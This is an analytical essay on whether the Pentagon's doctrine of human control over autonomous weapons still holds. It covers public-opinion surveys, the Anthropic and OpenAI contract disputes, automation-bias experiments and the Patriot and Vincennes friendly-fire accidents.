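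Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, varied the level of autonomy itself in three experiments on a representative American sample. The level of autonomy made little difference to how reliable people thought the system was. As autonomy increased, people trusted the operator less, and they also blamed the operator less when a mistake killed civilians.

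These results show that people offered a choice overwhelmingly want a human to pick the target. The Pentagon's promise of human control therefore offered something popular, which made it a sensible way to try to reassure people, whether or not it worked. None of the results shows that mentioning an operator wins over someone who would otherwise oppose a strike.

Survey research also shows how an official could talk the public out of opposing autonomous weapons. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which Horowitz told some respondents that autonomous weapons were more effective than other weapons, or would protect American troops. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Carpenter's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) disputed what his survey was supposed to prove. By Horowitz's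 account, she thought its scenarios favored the weapons. He replied that he had left out a scenario in which the weapons performed worse because her own survey had already established that people opposed them. He had used a convenience sample, so the direction of his result is more reliable than its size.

Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues found in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons* that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about targeting risks. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

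### Companies that wanted more than assurances

Project Maven, which Work set up in April 2017, used software to pick out objects in drone video. When thousands of employees at Google, one of the contractors, protested in 2018, the company answered that the software only flagged images for people to review. That division of work matched centaur doctrine almost exactly, but it didn't satisfy the employees, whose open letter objected to Google being in the business of war at all. In June 2018 Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, a rule it dropped in 2025.

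Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had no such objection to military work. It already had a Pentagon contract and wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January 2026 that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and the Pentagon insisted on those terms.

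Officials cited existing policy as a reason to reject Anthropic's limits. Sean Parnell, the chief Pentagon spokesman, said in February that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued that laws and Pentagon policies already dealt with both of Anthropic's concerns, and said the department had offered to acknowledge those laws and policies in writing. Michael was well placed to know the policy, because his office is one of those that must approve an autonomous weapon before it enters development under Directive 3000.09.

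The directive, however, doesn't contain the limit Anthropic wanted, because it allows a fully autonomous weapon if senior officials approve it. Acknowledging the directive would have left the Pentagon free to build such a weapon, while Anthropic's condition would have kept Claude out of it. This is the clearest case of officials offering a general assurance about human control instead of an enforceable limit.

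Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer on autonomous weapons than their dispute suggests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but that today's AI wasn't reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon separately objected to a supplier deciding how the military uses what it buys, but an official could hold that view and still want a human to approve every shot.

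Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, although a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Most Americans sided with the company on the principle, judging by the title of ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

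OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed, and published some of the terms. The military may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. On its own, that clause forbids very little, because the directive requires appropriate human judgment but does not require a person to approve each attack.

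The agreement also requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to pass the testing set out in the directive, which it cites by its date, January 2023. OpenAI argued that this reference fixes the standard even if the policy later changes. This could matter now that President Trump's June memorandum has ordered a new version. The company said that running its models only in the cloud, and not aboard a weapon, was another safeguard. That would keep them out of a drone that has lost its link, but not necessarily out of headquarters software that sends targets to drones.

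Assurances about human control did not satisfy Google's employees or Anthropic. OpenAI accepted a contract built around existing policy, but it also pointed to technical limits of its own, which suggests it did not want to rely on the policy alone.

### What allies signed, and what they believed

In February 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon reissued the directive, the State Department presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. The declaration isn't legally binding, but governments that endorse it agree, among other things, to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 eventually endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China or Russia.

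A government's endorsement of the declaration shows that it was willing to support Washington on the subject, but it is weaker evidence that American promises had calmed anyone. A careful military would take most of the measures in the declaration anyway, and an ally could sign it to please the United States or to gain a say in later rules.

Jungherr and colleagues' survey indirectly tests whether American assurances made military AI more acceptable to allied publics. If they did, people who trust the United States should be more comfortable with it. Among the allied countries surveyed, this was clearly true only in Britain, where one more point of trust on the seven-point scale was associated with just 0.04 more points of support. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, distrust of Russia was the better predictor. The survey had no question about American assurances, and by January 2026 other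 quarrels had probably shaped how Europeans felt about the United States. Still, these Europeans seem to have judged military AI more by the threat from Russia than by how much they trusted the United States.

Allied governments have been moving the same way. In June 2026, British defense officials were considering whether to drop a requirement that humans always choose the targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One official told the Financial Times that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO members were debating similar changes. The American directive is less strict than the British requirement and does not say that a person must always choose the target. A government considering relaxing its own rule has less need for an American promise that people will stay in charge.

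### When Washington promises less

The United States voted for UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but against one in November 2025. At the February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on responsible use. The United States and China did not, although the United States had backed the equivalent text in Seoul in 2024. The UN talks on these weapons that began with a 2013 mandate had still not produced an agreed definition by mid-2026, according to Just Security.

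Officials still make some promises of human control. The Air Force's statement about CCA came five months after the Spanish summit and was stricter than most of what Work said. But Washington has become less willing to sign such commitments alongside other governments or a company.

The administration may have voted against the resolution because it distrusts international agreements in general, whatever it thought about drones, so the vote doesn't show that the earlier reassurance was empty or that officials dropped it once it was no longer useful. A test would be whether the weapons change too. If the Pentagon gives fewer assurances but keeps building drones that wait for an operator, the assurances probably weren't the reason for keeping the operator. If drones that choose their own targets follow soon after the assurances stop, the assurances may have been delaying them, though better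 software could produce the same sequence.

The Pentagon's behavior suggests that it regards some promises as binding. Parnell said the department didn't want weapons without human involvement, yet it fought Anthropic for months, including in court, over a contract that would have kept the company's model out of such weapons. If a written limit had made no practical difference, the department could easily have accepted it. The department may have been defending the principle that suppliers don't set military policy, but that principle matters only if a supplier's limits can constrain what the military does.

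Spoken promises can also bind leaders, because breaking one can damage their standing with the people who heard it. Political scientists call this damage an audience cost. On this view, Work's pledge may have begun as a way to calm people and become one that a later official couldn't abandon without a scandal. The scandal could be considerable, since 81 percent of both Democrats and Republicans want a human to make the final decision. The Army's quick rewording of its ATLAS notice shows that officials do react to such alarm, even if they changed only the text.

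Fear of a backlash can deter officials, though, only if the public notices the breach. The Pentagon doesn't disclose which weapons its senior officials have reviewed, and an observer can't tell from a crater whether a person or a program chose the target. The public also has to stay angry. The drone experiment suggests that most Americans would accept a machine's choice if they believed it killed fewer civilians by mistake, and Work made that argument for autonomous weapons in 2021. An official who broke Work's 2016 pledge could greatly reduce the backlash by quoting him, provided that the public believed the evidence.

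Congress could make a breach easier to detect. According to Arms Control Today, the Senate panel's defense bill would require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene or stop them, and that the systems record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Investigators could use those records after a strike to establish whether an operator had made the decision.

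## Whether the doctrine was outgrown

A record of each targeting decision could show that an operator approved a strike, but not how carefully the operator considered it. This difference matters in judging whether autonomy has outgrown the centaur doctrine, because the doctrine can stay in force after it has stopped limiting autonomy in practice.

The argument that autonomy outgrew the doctrine has five premises. Some fights move faster than people can decide. Enemies will jam the links to operators. Machines will outnumber the people who control them. Rivals will hand decisions to machines, so the United States must do the same. And where people still approve attacks, their approval is often a formality.

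Shortly after the Pentagon announced Replicator in 2023, T. X. Hammes, a researcher at the US National Defense University, argued in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* that democracies have a moral duty to develop autonomous weapons and, if necessary, use them. He based his argument on jamming, numbers and rivals. He made an exception for hunting individuals with drones. Analysts have days or weeks to study each target in those cases, so he thought it would still be right to leave the decision to people.

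### Fights that are too fast

The best evidence about speed comes from missile defense. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley drew on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist with the Army's Patriot air defense system. He concluded that engagements with ballistic missiles are too complex and too short for a person to control directly. A mass attack could overwhelm operators who tried.

A Patriot that fires at ballistic missiles by itself doesn't break Robert Work's pledge, which already made an exception for such attacks. People can also stay involved in some fast engagements. The American C-RAM system, which uses a radar-controlled gun against incoming rockets and shells, can fire without supervision, but the military still requires an operator to authorize each engagement to reduce the risk of hitting its own side. Sparrow and Henschke (2023) report in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* that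 Paul Scharre, who helped write Directive 3000.09, has held this up as a model of centaur warfighting.

An exception for fast attacks can spread, though, if the same switch makes it easy to delegate against other targets. The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft and mistakes are more likely. Hawley's early studies found the mode unsuitable against ordinary air threats, and when the Army fielded the system in 1984, it told crews not to use it. The 1991 war with Iraq required defense against ballistic missiles, so crews switched to automatic, and the Army came to rely on it. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*.

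### Links that fail

Hammes called full autonomy the "logical conclusion" of the contest between drones and jammers, because a drone that needs neither a radio link nor GPS gives a jammer little to attack. But a drone can have the onboard guidance it needs to survive jamming without choosing its own target. Ukrainian pilots usually pick the target before the link fails and let software finish the attack.

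This works for a warehouse, or for a truck that is already on the pilot's screen. It doesn't work when the target appears only after the drone has lost contact, as a mobile missile launcher deep in enemy territory might. A commander who insists that a human choose the target must then program the drone to come home or accept that it will be wasted. Jamming is therefore a strong reason to delegate long searches for moving targets, but a much weaker reason to delegate most other attacks.

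### More machines than operators

Hammes expected modern factories to make enough drones to fly thousands at once, and he thought autonomy was the only practical way to use so many together. For now, a typical strike by one first-person-view drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, according to CSIS, including a pilot, someone who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides on the attack. Software could take over most of this work while the commander still makes that decision.

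Approvals would become the bottleneck only in a very large attack. Even then, a person could approve attacks on whole ships or tank formations, as in the example of 200 drones. Approving targets as a group is harder when the enemy's vehicles are scattered, so large numbers of drones threaten the limit on machines choosing targets mainly in attacks on dispersed forces.

### Rivals who delegate

Hammes thinks few decisions could be more unethical than sending citizens to war without the weapons to win. He doubts treaties would help, because bans on effective weapons, from a medieval pope's ban on crossbows onward, only briefly slowed their spread. CSIS is more concerned about the experience Russia gains from every engagement of its autonomous drones, and argues that the United States can't keep up by deliberating.

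Brecher, Niemi and Hill blamed American rules directly, claiming that legal and ethical constraints put US forces at risk of "a decisive military disadvantage". A reply in War on the Rocks objected that they were wrong about the policy, which doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and that they offered a false choice between values and military relevance.

The premise about rivals also assumes that delegating decisions to machines gives a military advantage, and the evidence is mixed. In 2025, soldiers on both sides in Ukraine often preferred a drone on a fiber-optic cable to one with AI targeting. The Russian drone that killed three people at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia never reached a propane tank. An enemy's choice to delegate a decision shows what its commanders believe will work, or what they are willing to risk. CSIS itself recommends experimenting in American training and exercises,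 which the Pentagon could do while still requiring a human decision in combat.

In the subtitle of his 2016 article on centaur warfighting, Scharre calls humans versus automation a "false choice". As Sparrow and Henschke summarize his case, machines are better at combining large amounts of data, reacting quickly and striking precisely, while people cope better with unexpected situations and moral dilemmas. A team of both should therefore beat either alone in most tasks, and a rival that removed its people would fight worse. Scharre allows that fully autonomous weapons may have some role, and he expects more operators to move from approving each engagement to supervising as fighting speeds up.

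His argument holds only if people continue to add something the software lacks, and actually do so in combat. They can't do that if they approve whatever the machine recommends.

### When approval is a formality

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its reliability justifies. Most earlier experiments on it used small American samples, often of pilots. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

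Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten test rounds. In most of these, they gave an answer, received advice from a teammate, and could then keep their answer or change it. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training, and they randomized whether the advice was right.

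Overall, they changed it 23 percent of the time. The rate after advice from an AI depended on what they knew about AI and how well they had done in practice.

| Participants | How often they changed their answer after AI advice |
|---|---|
| Least background in AI | 20 percent |
| Moderate background, where the rate peaked | 25 percent |
| Most background in AI | 16 percent |
| No practice answers right | More than 25 percent |
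| All practice answers right | 18 percent |

The figures for background in AI are estimates from a statistical model that holds other traits constant. They suggest that people who know a little about AI are the most easily swayed by it. That would be a worry if an army gave its operators only a short course.

Because the advice was sometimes right, the researchers also checked whether changing an answer helped. Among participants who had done badly in practice, those with the least background in AI improved their answers in only about half of their changes, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most. The participants who most needed good advice were therefore poor at recognizing it unless they understood the technology.

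Part of the effect may be deference to any adviser, since participants changed their answers more often for a well-trained human teammate than for a well-trained AI. The participants were ordinary adults working at a screen, and their mistakes put no lives at risk. Horowitz and Kahn argue that soldiers wouldn't do this particular task differently, but they didn't test any soldiers.

In one respect the experiment was easier than many real jobs, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An operator whose screen opens with a box around a suspected tank has no earlier opinion to defend, and may go along with the software more often than 23 percent of the time.

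Bad experiences with a machine may not always stop people from relying on it too much. Horowitz and Kahn cite a 2022 study by Chong and colleagues, who found that people often blamed themselves for failures and kept relying on an AI that performed poorly.

### The Patriot in 2003

In one of the Patriot accidents of the 2003 Iraq war, a battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Because such a missile would have threatened the battery, the rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defense.

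Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile without hurting anyone, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could launch until someone brought them back to ready. Then the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist, an error investigators later traced to radar interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile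 and found the F/A-18.

A person did make a decision that day, and the arrangement existed to give people more control. But the officer either didn't know what his order would do or forgot under pressure.

According to CSET, the Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and an operator confirmed an engagement on a track that the system had misidentified. This fits the Tornado case better than the later F/A-18 case, in which Hawley says the batteries were in automatic mode. If CSET is describing the Tornado, the crew died even though a human was in the loop.

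Training contributed. CSET quotes a description of crews who had learned to favor "trusting the system without question". Hawley wrote that Pentagon rules had required "positive human control" of such systems for about 20 years without clearly defining it, and that people considered the requirement met even when it meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment is just as undefined and could come to mean as little.

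*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Pentagon buys software. The equipment for distinguishing friendly aircraft from hostile ones performed poorly, a problem already seen in training exercises. The contractor left most user feedback until development was nearly complete, when changes were difficult. On this account, the crews were working with a defect they couldn't repair.

Both explanations are probably right. The faulty identification made the Tornado accident possible, and the crew didn't prevent it because they trusted the system. There are too few cases to say which mattered more. Hawley counted two shootdowns of friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, while *Machine Failing* counted three friendly-fire incidents among 12 because it included the F-16 incident.

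The Navy has used similar automation differently. On ships with the Aegis combat system, several trained sailors help identify an approaching aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might malfunction. CSET describes the Navy's approach as biased toward human decisions and the Army's as biased toward the machine.

The Navy's approach wasn't safe either, even though its sailors were ready to doubt the machine. When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Aegis had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display gave the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings in their heads or on scratch pads. According to *Machine Failing*, an engineer had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this.

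### The argument over AI targeting in Iran

Congress took up the problem again in 2026 because of the American war against Iran. In March, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer thought a strike on a school in Minab had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This outsider's judgment doesn't establish that software put the school on a target list.

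On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) published questions for defense officials in *Questions for Congress* about how the military uses AI in targeting and how it protects civilians.

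The witnesses' concern falls outside the doctrine's limits. Suppose software recommends striking a building based on old data, an officer approves it after a glance, and a missile flies to the coordinates. A person has chosen the target, directed the weapon and authorized the attack. The missile is semi-autonomous under the directive, and the attack formally meets every limit even if the building is a school. This example is invented and may not resemble what happened in Minab, but it shows that the doctrine assigned the decision to a person without requiring that person to check anything.

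The doctrine recommended using software to find targets. Work's own Project Maven led to the Maven Smart System, intelligence and targeting software that the Pentagon made a formal program in March 2026, according to CSIS.

The need for speed doesn't excuse a hasty approval of a strike on a building, as it might in missile defense, because a building stays where it is. If officers have only seconds for each building, it is usually because their commanders want to strike many targets in a day, and the commanders could choose to strike fewer.

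### What makes an approval effective

Approving an attack gives a person control over it only if they have time to consider it, information that doesn't all come from the same software, and real power to refuse.

Operators need time to understand the situation as well as to press a button. After the Patriot accidents, an Army general described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Someone who has watched an uneventful screen all day may spend most of that minute working out what is happening. Hawley thinks that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and that expecting them to do it reliably is unreasonable.

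The information has to be independent because a second person looking at the same false track is likely to believe it too. A camera image, another radar or a radio call to the aircraft could reveal the mistake. People must also be able to read the information quickly, which the Vincennes crew could not do.

To refuse an attack, an operator needs a button that clearly stops it and superiors who won't punish a reasonable refusal. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because he hadn't stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Work's later reliance on the commander's responsibility has the same weakness, because the Army can hold an officer responsible for a machine's mistake even if it never gave that officer a fair chance to prevent it.

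Requiring effective approval can make a weapon too slow to use. After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and required its own approval for each engagement. This gave people outside the battery a real power to refuse. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request, and Hawley wrote that the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

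Records of approvals don't show whether these conditions were met. Suppose software recommends 1,000 attacks, of which 50 are mistakes. One operator refuses 30 of the mistakes and 40 of the sound recommendations, which leaves 20 mistaken attacks. Another operator approves everything, which leaves 50. In both cases, officials could truthfully say that a human approved every attack.

Operators may refuse few recommendations because the software is accurate, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove carelessness. A better test would be to plant mistakes among the recommendations in an exercise and count how many the operators catch. The Air Force could run this test with Collaborative Combat Aircraft. It has promised that only a human operator will decide to release a weapon from these aircraft.

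Such tests would do the most good before the military buys a system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and proposes certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The Patriot's history partly supports this. After 2003, the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications, which required no new hardware. But as of 2017 the Army hadn't lengthened their training by much, and Hawley reported that similar mistakes still happened in tests.

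### Machines that direct people

Sparrow and Henschke think "minotaur" describes future human-machine teams better than "centaur". A centaur has a human head and a horse's body, which suggests that people lead and machines carry out their orders. A minotaur has a bull's head on a human body, and they expect more teams like this, in which software decides and people do the physical work.

They reason that computers are already better at many mental tasks in war than robots are at physical ones, especially on land. Software can identify and rank targets, but people still have to haul ammunition, repair engines and clear buildings. Amazon's warehouses already work this way, with algorithms telling employees what to fetch and where to find it.

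This could happen without soldiers receiving formal orders from a machine. If an AI combines information from many sensors, a soldier who ignores its advice may endanger the rest of the squad, so soldiers would gradually come to treat the advice as an order. On this view, people who defer to the machine may be behaving sensibly, because it has more information than they do. Their deference isn't automation bias if their trust in the machine is justified, but their approval adds little either way.

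In a minotaur, software would set the tasks and tactics, which would break the doctrine's limit on direction even if a soldier pulled every trigger. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that C-RAM, Scharre's model centaur, is already a minotaur, since its operators are unlikely to overrule it. They offer no data on how often those operators refuse to fire. They also admit that the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is exaggerated and depends on who is counted as part of the team. For example, a squad that takes directions from an AI may still answer to a human officer.

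In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that people should keep the final decision in close ground combat. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorized his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

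Ramos thinks software that compared the reports and pointed out contradictions might have helped him, but he would still not let it decide. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers judge such scenes by inferring intent, while AI only compares patterns and calculates probabilities, and he doesn't think more data and computing power will change that.

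His own story supports machine advice more clearly than it supports human judgment, since a capable officer with several sources made the mistake. It can't show what future software will be unable to do. But it shows that several sources can agree and still be wrong, and such agreement would also mislead an operator checking an AI's recommendation.

Ramos and Hammes disagree less than their titles suggest. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. Most of Hammes's examples of autonomous weapons already in service are naval mines, torpedoes and anti-ship missiles. They disagree mainly about land, where soldiers and civilians mix. But Ramos may be too confident about the air, since the Patriot air-defense system's software classified a Tornado jet as a missile.

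Better software could eventually resolve Ramos's objection, but not the one in *Programmed to Obey*, where Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people do. Hammes replies to such moral objections that a person killed by a machine has lost no more dignity than one killed by a tired, angry or prejudiced soldier.

### Broken, emptied or redefined

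"Outgrown" can refer to three outcomes, and each requires different evidence.

| Outcome | What happens to the human decision | Closest example | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit was broken | Software makes a decision that the doctrine reserved for people | The reported Ukrainian attack near Chasiv Yar in 2024, which the doctrine didn't bind | An American weapon attacks targets that nobody chose, outside Work's exceptions |
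| The limit was kept but lost its force | A person still approves but hardly ever changes the result | The Patriot crews of 2003 | Operators used to catch the machine's mistakes and now approve them |
| The limit was redefined | Officials count an earlier or broader decision as human control | Work's 2021 principles | A new weapon satisfies the later wording but not the earlier one |

Speed, jamming, numbers and competition from rivals are reasons to break a limit on autonomy or redefine it. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, can make a limit ineffective even if the official rule stays the same.

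Redefinition is the hardest to notice because it leaves no violation to report. Hammes wrote that autonomous weapons keep a human who "starts the loop", since people design them, program them and decide where to send them. By his own account, this is also true of a landmine, because someone chose where to bury it and how much weight would set it off. His standard therefore restricts very little. Work's 2021 principles are stricter because they require whoever authorizes an attack to understand what the weapon will do, but they still allow the tank-hunting drone that his March 2016 pledge seemed to rule out.

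The Patriot accidents happened more than a decade before Work stated the doctrine, so they don't show that it lost its force. They suggest that human approval was already unreliable in some units when he promised it. Hawley published his warning in January 2017, while Work was still deputy secretary, and Scharre's preface presented the Patriot's history as a lesson for the Third Offset. Showing that approval has weakened since then would require knowing how long officers spent on each target in 2016 and in the Iran war, and how often they refused.
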